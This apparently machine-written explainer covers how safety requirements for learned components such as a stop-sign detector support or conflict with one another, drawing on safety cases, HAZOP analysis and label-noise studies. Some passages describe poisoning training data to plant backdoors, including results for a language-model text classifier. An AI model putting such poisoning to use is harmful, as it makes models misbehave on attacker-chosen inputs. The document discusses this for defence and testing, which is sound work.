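# How safety requirements for machine learning support and oppose one another, from data quality to model performance

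## Safety requirements for a learned component and how two of them can relate

In machine learning (ML), a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of an engineer writing the rules by hand. An ML component is software built this way that forms part of a larger system. Cars contain ML components that find pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and researchers have built one that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. If a failure could hurt someone, the developer has to show that the component meets its safety requirements, which are stated conditions on the component, its data or its use that keep the risk of the whole system acceptable.

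A learned component usually has to meet many safety requirements at once. It has to miss little, raise few false alarms, keep working in bad weather, answer in time, resist tampering, and let people find out why it gave a particular output. Work on one requirement often makes another easier or harder to meet. For example, labelling the training images carefully helps the model that learns from them, while explaining a model's outputs in detail can help an outsider copy it.

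### Data in place of a specification

Engineers build a conventional braking controller from a specification that lists what the program must do for each kind of input. They divide it into smaller requirements, and a reviewer can trace each one to particular lines of code. Nobody has managed to write such a list for recognising a stop sign. One high-definition colour frame holds over six million pixel values, and the combinations that make up a stop sign at dusk, half hidden behind a branch, are too many to list. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, remains of limited use for perception because the properties worth proving mirror human sight and are hard to define formally.

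In supervised learning, the most common approach for such tasks, the developer collects a training set T = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input such as an image and each y is its label. Some unknown function f is assumed to map inputs to their correct labels. Training looks for a function h that approximates f by adjusting the model's parameters until a loss function, which measures the distance between h's outputs and the labels, becomes small. The examples therefore determine what h classifies as a stop sign. For this reason, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the data as an encoding of the requirements. If labellers draw boxes too tightly around partly hidden signs, they in effect introduce an error into the specification.

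Data still make a poor specification, because they fix the wanted output only for the examples in the set and carry unwritten assumptions. For example, a team that photographs road signs only in summer has in effect assumed, probably without noticing, that the system will not operate in snow. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that beliefs about where a system will operate often stay implicit in the choice of training data, and lists specifying those data among the unsolved problems of requirements engineering.

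Without a specification, engineers lose more than formal proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) observes that specifications also make unit tests and modular design possible. They let an engineer reason about one module on the assumption that its neighbour stays within stated limits. The paper uses a partial substitute called a perception contract, a simpler function built from data that gives a range meant to contain the real perception module's output in some part of the environment. An engineer can then verify the vehicle's control software against the contract. Whether the real module stays inside the range still has to be tested on recorded inputs and outputs, so the safety argument still depends on data.

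### Safety cases and AMLAS

Since no reviewer can check the component line by line, the developer has to argue for its safety from other evidence. A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control have long required safety cases. Developers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram language. The top-level claim might be that an object detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. The developer splits this claim into smaller ones, records the reason for the split and the assumptions behind it, and continues until each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. The argument holds only in its stated context, so a case made for British roads does not cover French ones.

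AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns an ML component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the scope of the claim, translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then assure the data, the training, the verification and the deployment in turn. The method provides an argument pattern for each stage, which developers complete with their own evidence. If a test fails late in the process, they may have to return to an early stage.

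Several teams have applied the method, including the developers of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. The method's main published example, a stop-sign detector described by Paterson and colleagues, is weaker evidence because it only illustrates the argument and its numbers were not measured on a real vehicle. Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, or how to justify data requirements from a safety point of view.

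### The lifecycle and eight properties

AMLAS grew out of the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, which divides the machine-learning lifecycle into four stages. Data management covers collecting, labelling and cleaning samples, as well as augmentation, which adds samples derived from existing ones or from simulation. In model learning, developers choose a type of model and train it. Model verification tests the trained model on data not used in training and sometimes includes formal proof of particular properties. Deployment covers putting the model into the system, monitoring it and updating it. The stages form a loop because developers return to the data if the model performs poorly in training, and to the data or the training if verification fails. Samples gathered in operation can also be used for the next version.

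Ashmore and colleagues ask four things of the data:

- Relevant data match the intended use. A set that contains only German road signs is irrelevant to a car for British roads.
- Complete data cover the conditions of use in suitable combinations. If every photograph of a cow shows a meadow, a model may learn the meadow.
- Balanced data contain enough samples of each class in proportion to the others.
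- Accurate data record the world faithfully, in the sensor readings and in the labels.

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. A data set with a thousand stop signs and a thousand give-way signs is balanced, but it is still incomplete if every picture was taken in sunshine. Data accuracy is difficult because some examples have no agreed right label. For instance, Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

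The trained model should also have four properties. A performant model scores well on measures that suit its task and the system around it. Model accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is only one such measure and can be very misleading. If one frame in a hundred shows a stop sign, a detector that never reports any is right 99% of the time. A robust model keeps its performance when inputs differ from the training data, for example because a road is flooded or a sensor is failing. A reusable model can be used, whole or in part, in a system it was not designed for, which saves training time but can carry old faults into the new system. An interpretable model, also called explainable, provides information that helps people analyse its outputs.

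The eight cover response time and security only indirectly. Ashmore and colleagues expect a good model to answer within a given time, and they treat malicious training samples as a threat to the relevance of the data.

### A stop-sign detector and its requirements

The detector in the AMLAS example receives frames from a car's video camera. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and assigns the object a class such as "car" or "stop sign". A database of tracked objects combines these results with information from other channels, and a decision component turns the combined information into braking or steering. Paterson and colleagues give the detector three safety requirements in terms of the road (SR) and then two in terms of the model (MLR).

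| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| SR1 | The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres |
| SR2 | In each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% |
| SR3 | The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | Mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90 |
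| MLR2 | MLR1 holds across stated ranges of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage |

The reasoning behind SR1 starts with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in that distance gives an acceptable miss rate per sign. Because the camera takes many frames of every sign, the rate per sign is then converted to a rate per frame. The 80 metres depend on the car's top speed and its longest braking distance on a bad road.

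At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second (an assumed rate) records about 180 frames in that time, and a 95% requirement allows the detector to miss nine of them. That seems harmless if the 95% applies to each sign separately. But if testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

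SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason risks being hit from behind. At the same frame rate, an error probability just under 1% would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the requirement makes sense only if the decision component acts on agreement among several frames. Agreement helps less when the errors share a cause, such as an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame. SR3 concerns signs that apply to other traffic. On a motorway, for example, the car's database must not assign a sign meant for the exit road to the main carriageway.

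The model requirements need some definitions. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right:

recall = true detections / (true detections + missed signs)

precision = true detections / (true detections + false detections)

Whether a detection counts as true depends on how closely the predicted box matches the correct one. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The tester sets the minimum IoU for a true detection, often 0.5. The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the developer chooses the score above which a box is reported. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve.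 Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over the object classes and, in some versions, also over several IoU minimums.

mAP thus folds misses, false reports and misplacement into one number, which is convenient for training and awkward for a safety argument. Two detectors can both score 0.90 while one errs mostly by missing signs and the other mostly by inventing them. The score takes no account of the 80-metre limit, and IoU does not measure metres. Shift a box of 20 by 20 pixels sideways by five pixels and its IoU falls to 0.6; do the same to a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the same sign at closer range, and it is still about 0.9. Paterson and colleagues accordingly require the developers to show that a model that meets MLR1 also meets SR1, SR2 and SR3, among other things by calculating real distances from the video.

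MLR2 is the robustness requirement. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare has four settings. Ambient light, obscuration of the sign (none, 10% or 50%) and damage to the sign have three each. Together these give 1,728 combinations. An average of 0.90 over all of them could include a very poor result for a damaged sign in fog, so a tester has to look at the conditions separately. The requirements on the detector's data and the choice among candidate models follow from these conditions.

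### Four relations between two requirements

The vocabulary for how requirements interact comes from industrial control, where engineers have to protect the same plant against accidents (safety) and against attacks (security). Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, credit the four relations to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, who described them in 2010. Applied to any two requirements, they are:

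- Conditional dependency: the system can meet one requirement only if it meets the other.
- Mutual reinforcement: meeting one makes the other easier to meet.
- Antagonism, or conflict: meeting one makes the other harder or impossible to meet.
- Independence: neither has an effect on the other.

The standard example of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) models this door in a range of formal notations. In one of them, Event-B, one rule opens the door when there is a fire and another keeps it shut when there is a burglar. The door cannot satisfy both rules if the two events coincide. The model is therefore consistent only on the assumption that fire and burglary never happen together, which Kolb and colleagues call unrealistic.

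Li and Hankin propose detecting antagonism by counting. The engineer writes descriptions of safe and unsafe states. A state's safety degree is the number of safe descriptions it matches minus the number of unsafe ones, and its security degree is calculated in the same way. A change to the system has conflicting effects if it raises one degree and lowers the other. Their test case is a pipeline whose pump and valve must both shut off when a sensor reports abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections between the controllers, the shut-off fails, so safety here depends on security. A backup response can still restore safety, until a security patch accidentally blocks it. The method is crude because a trivial description counts as much as a serious one, but it requires the engineer to state what would count as a gain or a loss.

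The definitions of these relationships are not fully settled. Kolb and colleagues conclude from their survey of fourteen modelling methods that the interactions are still poorly understood, and they note that reinforcement often runs in one direction only. Independence also has more than one definition. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) counts "mutually exclusive" interactions as independent, but two events that rule each other out are not independent in the statistical sense that Kolb and colleagues use. For ML components, the useful definition is the plain one, that neither requirement affects the other.

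All four relations occur in machine learning. Model performance depends conditionally on data security, because an attacker who adds doctored images to a training set can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. A stop-sign detector might then pass all its ordinary tests but miss every sign that carries a certain sticker. Ashmore and colleagues regard detecting such backdoors as an open problem, so developers have to rely on trustworthy data sources and protected transfer.

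Simpler models are an example of reinforcement. A simple model is less likely to fit accidental noise in its training data, which helps robustness, and its workings are easier to follow, which helps explainability. Strictly speaking, this is one measure that serves two requirements. The same measure is also an example of antagonism, because limiting a model's complexity often reduces its accuracy. The developer therefore has to consider how simplicity affects each pair of requirements, rather than whether it is good for safety in general.

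For independence, consider response time and the weather in the training images. A neural network typically performs the same number of calculations for every input, so a team can add pictures of fog and retrain the same network without changing the time it needs per frame. (Many detectors merge overlapping boxes afterwards, and that step takes longer in a crowded scene, so for the whole component the independence is approximate.)

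### Three meanings of conflict

When developers report that two requirements conflict, they may mean that no possible model meets both, that no model meets both with the current data, method or budget, or that work on the two requirements competes for the same people's time. These situations call for different remedies.

Impossibility is the rarest kind of conflict. Suppose an advertising board shows a life-size picture of a stop sign, and from a certain distance the camera image matches that of a real sign pixel for pixel. A model computes its output from the image, so it must give the same answer to both. It will either miss the real sign or report the false one, and more training can't change that. Ashmore and colleagues call this part of a model's error irreducible. SR1 and SR2 tolerate some mistakes, so the conflict becomes unavoidable only if such images are common. The developer then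 has to resolve it outside the model, by relaxing a requirement, restricting where the car may drive, or giving the system another source of information, such as a map of known stop signs. The same approach works for the locked door, whose requirements conflict only if a door must be open to everyone or to no one. A door with a push bar inside and no handle outside lets people escape and keeps burglars out.

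Far more often, two requirements conflict only because of the data, methods or computation currently available. With few pictures of heavy rain, every candidate detector may fail either SR1 or SR2 in a downpour, although a model that meets both could exist. Developers can then collect more data, try another method or use more computation. For example, Ashmore and colleagues mention that when no single classifier strikes an acceptable balance between true and false reports, developers can combine several into one that performs better than any of them alone. Relaxing SR2 instead would reduce safety to make up for a lack of pictures.

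Two requirements can conflict simply because they compete for staff time. For example, a group of labellers may have only a month to redraw loose bounding boxes and label new fog images, both of which would improve the detector. A manager can hire more people, move the deadline, or start with the job that removes more risk. It would be a mistake to present the resulting compromise in the safety case as a technical trade-off, because a few more weeks would have made it unnecessary.

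A conflict usually first appears when a search fails, for example when none of forty trained models passes both tests. That result is evidence about the data and method used. Showing that no model could pass both tests requires an argument that covers every model, like the one from identical images, and a statement of what is held fixed, such as a single camera or a door with only one lock.

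## Finding the interactions before training begins

A team can suspect many conflicts between requirements before training begins, based on the requirements themselves and experience with similar models. It can then plan tests to confirm them, rather than discovering a conflict after collecting the data and training forty models that fail.

### Comparing requirements in pairs

The team first lists each requirement under the lifecycle stage where it has to be met. For the stop-sign detector, data management requires accurate bounding boxes, images of all the weather conditions in MLR2, and trustworthy image sources. Model learning requires the mean average precision of 0.90 and resistance to manipulated signs. Verification requires explanations that show a tester why the detector missed a sign. In deployment, the detector has to respond in time, accept security updates, and resist copying.

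Next, the team compares the requirements two at a time. A list of n requirements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten requirements make 45. Each pair needs two questions, because an effect can run in one direction only: accurate boxes improve the model, but a better model does nothing for boxes that labellers have already drawn. Many pairs need only a line. For the others, the team records:

- the relation (conditional dependency, reinforcement, antagonism or independence);
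- its direction;
- the mechanism, meaning whatever in the data, the model or the system connects the two requirements;
- the evidence, which may be a bare argument, a published experiment on another model or a measurement on this one;
- the person who must test the entry, and by which stage.

SR1 and SR2 are antagonistic in both directions for a fixed model, because lowering the confidence threshold reduces missed signs but increases false ones, and raising it does the reverse. This can be established without an experiment. The number of false signs added per extra detection is unknown until a model exists, so the entry names the developer who will measure it.

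The method used to meet a requirement can also change how it interacts with other requirements. Adding images of rain to the training data can make a detector more robust to rain without affecting its response time, but using a larger network for the same purpose lengthens it. An entry should therefore name the method as well as the requirement.

### Guide words and a checklist

People who compare requirements from memory tend to find the pairs they already know. Since the 1970s, chemical engineers have used a more systematic search called Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP). A group of experts divides the plant into parts, called nodes, and combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" with what each node handles. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow", and the group looks for its causes, its consequences and a remedy.

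*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to systems with ML components. It applies the method to the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model. Some guide words get a new meaning, such as "less", which refers to too little data instead of too little water. Others are new, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

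Qi and colleagues study an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. Their system-level analysis lists misclassification as a possible cause of a crash but does not cover the detector's training. Their lifecycle analysis treats labelling as a separate node, where the deviation "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy. The recorded cause is human error, and the remedies are to check the labels and set a minimum reliability for critical objects. Qi and colleagues call the low accuracy a latent hazard because it cannot cause an accident directly.

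For the stop-sign detector, the same search leads from a missed sign to low recall, then to the labelling node, and finally to boxes drawn too tightly around half-hidden signs. The team now has a mechanism and a remedy to enter in its matrix, although the evidence is still thin. Qi and colleagues recorded expert judgement about one vehicle and did not test how much correcting the labels would improve accuracy. They also connect the levels partly by matching guide words, which they acknowledge experts choose subjectively.

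Because HAZOP works from failures back to causes, it is better at finding dependencies than antagonisms. The team can compensate by examining each remedy for side effects. For instance, Qi and colleagues list a deeper network as one remedy for imprecise feature extraction, but a deeper network needs more computation per frame and may produce its output too late.

For conflicts between safety and security, a ready-made list exists. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, set out areas where the two disciplines tend to clash, ordered by phase from requirements to operation, with a further group on risk assessment. They say that developers are often unaware of these areas, though they give no figures. Their list is not specific to machine learning, but it translates into questions about the detector:

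- Redundancy: does a second, different detector back up the first? It protects against accidental faults, but its supply chain gives an attacker another way in.
- Development environment: will the team freeze its training software for the whole project? Safety engineers want few changes, and attackers benefit from software that nobody patches.
- Timing: how much does encryption add to the longest time a frame can take? Some protections against timing attacks add random delays, which are a safety concern in themselves.
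- Updates: who revalidates the detector after a security patch, and how long does this take?
- Response to an attack: may anyone shut the detector down while the car is moving? Security staff typically isolate a compromised system, but the car may need it to reach a safe state.
- Risk estimates: has the team treated likelihood and consequence as independent? This is usual for accidents, but a more damaging attack may also be more attractive to an attacker.

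Menon and Vidalis stress that each area on the list is only a place to look for conflict, and that a particular system may have none there.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

A checklist contains conflicts that engineers have already met. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), try to predict new ones. They study how a defence designed against one threat to security, privacy or fairness affects a different risk. They conjecture that defences affect unrelated risks through overfitting and memorisation.

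A model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data, and the gap in accuracy measures by how much. Memorisation concerns a single training example i:

mem(i) = P(model is right about i, after training with i) − P(model is right about i, after training without i)

If a detector recognises an oddly painted stop sign only after training on that picture, mem is close to 1. A model can memorise rare examples and still do well on new data, so the two quantities have to be treated separately. Duddu and colleagues list eight factors that influence them.

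| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set | More examples reduce overfitting |
| Tail length | How many classes have only a few examples, which models tend to memorise |
| Number of input attributes | With more attributes, the model memorises each one less |
| Priority of stable attributes | How far the model relies on features that stay informative when conditions change |
| Curvature smoothness | How smooth the function is that training minimises |
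| Distinguishability | How clearly the model's outputs differ between data sets, between groups of people or between models |
| Distance to the decision boundary | How far the training examples lie from the point where the model changes its answer |
| Capacity | How many parameters the model has, and so how much it can memorise |

Their guideline for predicting an interaction has four steps:

1. Find the factors that the literature connects with both the defence and the risk.
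2. Compare the signs for each factor. If the defence and the risk both go up with the factor, or both go down with it, the defence should increase the risk. If the signs differ, it should reduce the risk.
3. If all the factors agree, accept the prediction. If they disagree, an expert decides which one dominates. Smoothness, distinguishability and boundary distance are the usual candidates, because attacks exploit them directly.
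4. Test the prediction and check whether other factors alter it.

Step 3 relies heavily on the expert's judgment. For example, adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs, shares six factors with membership inference, an attack that finds out whether a given record was in the training data. Training-set size, tail length, stable attributes and boundary distance suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of this attack, while distinguishability and capacity suggest that it raises it. In experiments, adversarial training raised the risk. An expert who gives most weight to distinguishability predicts this correctly, but one who gives most weight to boundary distance does not, although both factors count as dominant. Duddu and colleagues report that the guideline agrees with published results in most cases. However, they took the signs from the same literature,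 so this agreement is weak evidence that the guideline works for pairs nobody has studied.

Two new predictions are a better test, although Duddu and colleagues chose them because they already had the code. The researchers predicted that training a model to treat groups of people equally would make it harder to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, since both depend on how much the outputs differ between groups. They trained networks on census records to predict income. With ten input attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error was 0.85 for the ordinary model and 0.95 for the fair one, while accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the errors were almost the same, as the researchers had also predicted.

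They also predicted that publishing explanations would reveal properties of the training data as a whole. The attacker had to tell from the explanations alone whether women made up half of the training set or some other share. For most shares, the attack was more accurate than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Larger networks leaked more. When the alternative was 10% women, accuracy with one explanation method rose from 48% for the smallest network to 70% for the largest.

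Duddu and colleagues expected more input attributes to reduce the risk, but the results only partly support this. With the same method and shares, the attack's accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35. However, the parameter counts in the experiment on network size imply that those networks used all 42 attributes, and the attack was 70% accurate against the largest one.

Both main predictions were correct in direction, which supports using the framework to decide what to test. The framework is less useful for the stop-sign detector's other requirements because it doesn't cover response time or misplaced bounding boxes, and because both tests used tables of personal data instead of images.

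### Requirements as demands for stability

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) instead explain conflicts by treating each requirement as an invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour must stay stable under a particular kind of change. A robust model performs equally well when the environment changes. A private one behaves almost the same if one person's record is removed from its training data, and a fair one does not change its decisions based on a protected attribute such as age. An explainable model ignores irrelevant changes and responds predictably to relevant ones. Accuracy on the original data, by contrast, improves with any correlation the model can use.

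Two requirements conflict when one forbids the model from using information that would help it meet the other. Suppose most stop signs in the training images stand beside a white line on the road. A detector that uses the line may score better on similar images, but it will do worse when snow covers the line. To find such conflicts, the team can list, for each requirement, the changes in the input that must not affect the output, and then check whether using the information that changes would help meet another requirement.

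Binkyte and colleagues go further and argue that knowledge of cause and effect can reduce or resolve these conflicts. A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, shows the developer what to keep and what to remove. They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts hospital readmission. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which the model is allowed to use, and through insurance type, which it is not allowed to use. The measurements also contain artefacts specific to each hospital.

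The study compared five methods: an ordinary model, one with noise added to every input, one with a fairness penalty, one with partial causal knowledge and one built from the full causal graph. The full-graph model kept only the laboratory results and the hospital, and it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partial-knowledge model, which was trained on data from more hospitals, did best on a hospital absent from both models' training data.

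This is a weak test of the claim, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They wrote the simulation, gave the model the true graph and tried only one set of numbers. They measured explainability as the share of the model's variation that came from permitted inputs, so a model with only permitted inputs scored 1.0 automatically. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance type, so removing that variable improved both. Only the full-graph model received the hospital as an input, which may explain some of its accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues reply that the graph justifies including the hospital.

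The result on the unseen hospital matters most for the stop-sign detector, and there more varied training data worked better than the full graph. A graph also cannot resolve every conflict. For example, it cannot separate the advertising board from the real sign when their images are identical. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions remain, such as the one between strong privacy and usefulness. They also note that explicit graphs become harder to specify as the number of variables grows, which is a serious obstacle when the input is millions of pixels.

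### Measuring interactions with Amulet

Predictions of either kind need testing, and *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for doing so. The library covers eight risks, including manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, model theft, leaks of information about the training data, and discrimination. A developer can apply a defence against one risk and then measure another, for example by checking how many manipulated inputs the model still classifies correctly, as a share of the total, or how often a stolen copy agrees with the original.

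The clearest result from Waheed and colleagues shows why a matrix entry should state its conditions. They tested whether differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training record by adding noise during training, also stops backdoors in a text classifier built on a language model with three billion parameters. When they poisoned 67 of 67,349 training records, the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered inputs without the defence and on 2% with a strict privacy setting. When they poisoned 3,367 records, it worked on 99% even with the defence. Differential privacy protected the model against the smaller attack but not the larger one, so a team that tested only one number of poisoned records would have recorded the wrong relation between privacy and security.

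Three other experiments concerned image and census models. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on an attacker's ability to infer a person's race or sex. Removing outliers from the training data, a defence against poisoning, hardly changed how closely an attacker could copy the model, so this defence and the risk of model theft are roughly independent. However, removing 10% of the examples reduced accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, from 84% to 75%.

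The remaining experiment, on adversarial training and theft, is harder to interpret. On census data, the copy agreed with the original 95% of the time under the weakest training, rising to 98% as the training became stronger. Waheed and colleagues suggest that such training may make theft easier, but they give no figure for an undefended model in that comparison. In the outlier experiment, a copy of an undefended census model agreed with its original 99% of the time, more than any copy of an adversarially trained one. The set-ups may differ, but the figures do not establish that adversarial training made theft easier on these data.

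Amulet cannot yet combine two defences that act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. A developer who needs both has to build a separate test for the combination.

### Eight entries for the stop-sign detector

With these methods, the team can fill in a first version of its matrix. An arrow shows the direction of the effect.

| Pair | Relation | Mechanism | Evidence so far | Who tests it, and how |
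|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes → location error (SR3) | Reinforcement | The model learns the labellers' errors | Expert analysis by Qi and colleagues of labels and accuracy in another vehicle | Data engineer redraws a sample of boxes and retrains |
| Images of all weather → robustness (MLR2) | Conditional dependency | Without images of heavy fog, nobody can show that the detector works in it | Follows from MLR2 | Test engineer counts images per condition |
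| Few misses (SR1) ↔ few false signs (SR2) | Antagonism, for a fixed model | A lower threshold adds true and false boxes | Follows from the threshold | Model developer plots precision against recall |
| Trustworthy images → few misses (SR1) | Conditional dependency | Poisoned images can plant a backdoor | Experiments by Waheed and colleagues on face photographs | Security engineer checks sources and plants a trial backdoor |
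| Resistance to manipulated signs → precision score (MLR1) | Antagonism, with adversarial training | The model loses features that are useful but easy to disturb | On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 83% to 71% at a moderate setting (Waheed and colleagues) | Model developer trains with and without the defence |
| Detailed explanations → protection against copying | Antagonism | Explanations reveal where the model changes its answer | Experiments surveyed by Duddu and colleagues | Security engineer tries to copy the model with and without them |
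| Quick security updates ↔ validated software | Antagonism | Each patch needs revalidation, and waiting leaves the weakness open | Engineering practice described by Menon and Vidalis | Safety engineer times a full revalidation |
| More fog images → response time | Independence, approximately | The same network does the same calculations | Argument only | Integration engineer times crowded scenes on the car's computer |

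None of the evidence comes from the stop-sign detector. The two entries that follow from definitions still apply to it, but the experiments used models that classify whole images or records, while this detector also has to locate signs. The team should test an entry early if a mistake in it would be hard to correct later. For example, if the detector turns out to need more fog images, someone may have to wait for winter to take them.

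Pairwise comparison can also miss a conflict that arises through a third requirement. Removing outliers protects the training set against poisoning, and adding a few images of rare weather improves coverage. But those rare images may be the outliers, in which case the security engineer deletes images the data engineer has just collected. The team can catch this by asking, for every measure in the matrix, which data or model features it changes and who else relies on them.

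### When the team misses an interaction

A missed antagonism often shows up when a fix for one requirement breaks another. Suppose the detector fails SR1 and a developer lowers the confidence threshold. The detector now passes SR1 but fails SR2. If the team reruns only the SR1 test, it may not discover the false stop sign detections until the car brakes for no reason on the road.

A missed dependency on data is more likely to produce uneven results. The detector may do badly on half-hidden signs even when its average score is good, and longer training does not help because the boxes labelled around those signs are wrong. If the same people labelled the test images, those labels may contain the same errors, so even the separate result for half-hidden signs can look good. The error then shows only when someone compares the detector's positions with distances measured on a real road.

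Interactions that involve security may not show up in standard tests. In one test by Waheed and colleagues, a poisoned network classified 91.2% of ordinary face photographs correctly, the same as a clean network, but gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 96% of the images with the trigger. To find these interactions, the tester has to carry out the attack.

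## How accurate data supports model performance and the evidence for it

Suppose a labeller overlooks a stop sign half hidden by a hedge in a frame from the car's camera. Training on that frame pushes the detector towards treating similar signs as background. If the frame is in the test set instead, the detector stays the same but its score changes, because finding the sign counts as a false detection and missing it isn't penalised. Teams often split one labelled collection into training and test data, so one labeller's habit of missing such signs can both harm the detector and distort its score.

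Labellers can omit an object, misplace its box or give it the wrong class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled four widely used image collections to measure how often each error occurs. Annotators marked every possible object in three rounds, two people drew a box for each mark, and at least eleven judged its class. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 62,649 original labels, had 5,249 omitted objects, 2,385 misplaced boxes and 85 wrong classes. Omissions were also the most common error in the other three collections. But many experiments on labelling errors study wrong classes, so their results apply only partly to a stop-sign detector.

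### Random and systematic errors

A labelling error is random if it is unrelated to what the image shows, as when someone presses the wrong key. It is systematic if it follows a rule, as when labellers skip every sign below a certain size. Researchers who simulate wrong classes make a similar distinction. *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) explains that symmetric noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability, while asymmetric noise follows structured rules. The paper adds that labels produced by an existing model often carry systematic biases. A team that lets an old detector draw the first boxes may therefore copy its systematic errors.

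More data can make up for random errors. Take a two-class problem, such as whether a patch of an image contains a stop sign, and write the true label y as +1 or −1. Let x be a feature of the patch, such as the amount of red in it, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learning algorithm can use x if the average of xy differs from 0, which it does if red patches tend to be signs. Now flip each label with probability r. The observed label is y with probability 1 − r and −y with probability r, so

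average of x × observed label = (1 − r) × average of xy − r × average of xy = (1 − 2r) × average of xy

The flips weaken the signal by a factor of 1 − 2r. They hardly change the scatter around it, because reversing the sign of a product does not change its size. The sampling error of an average over n examples falls as 1/√n, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples to detect the weaker signal as reliably as before.

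At an error rate of 10% the factor is 1.56, and at 20% it is 2.78, so a team that could manage with 10,000 correctly labelled patches would need about 15,600 or 27,800 respectively. The factor reaches 25 at an error rate of 40%, and at 50% the labels contain no information. These figures are approximate. The calculation assumes that each feature predicts the label only weakly and that errors are equally likely in both directions, and it does not cover the ways a neural network combines its features.

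Random omissions affect only one of the two classes, so they lower the detector's confidence in that class. If labellers leave out 20% of signs at random, a detector trained to estimate probabilities will give a perfectly clear sign a confidence of about 0.8 instead of nearly 1. The developer can allow for this when setting the confidence threshold.

Systematic errors do not average out. If labellers skip every sign narrower than 15 pixels, all the training patches that show such a sign carry the label "background". The detector then learns the labellers' rule instead of the true function f, and a million more frames from the same labellers would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. The result depends on which label is most common for a given kind of image. Random errors at moderate rates leave the correct label in the majority, but systematic errors can make a wrong label the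 most common.

### Experiments with wrong training labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) report the most reassuring results in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correct one, and tested the networks on clean data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network was still 91% accurate with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten. A perceptron, the simplest model they tried, fell to about 40% on MNIST at the highest noise level.

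These results allow a rough check of the sample-size relation. Adding α random labels to each correct one reduces the signal to 1/(1 + α) of its original strength, so the whole training set has to grow as (1 + α)² and the number of correct labels as 1 + α. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one should therefore require 51/11, or about 4.6, times as many correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed five times as many to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, about 2,000 with 10 random labels per correct one and 10,000 with 50.

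They also tested label errors in which some wrong digits were more likely than others. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. This is encouraging for confusions between whole classes, but the errors depended only on the digit's class, not on the individual picture. If a labeller misreads only badly written fours, the wrong label becomes the most common one for those images. The experiment did not include such groups of images, and the half-hidden stop signs are another example of them.

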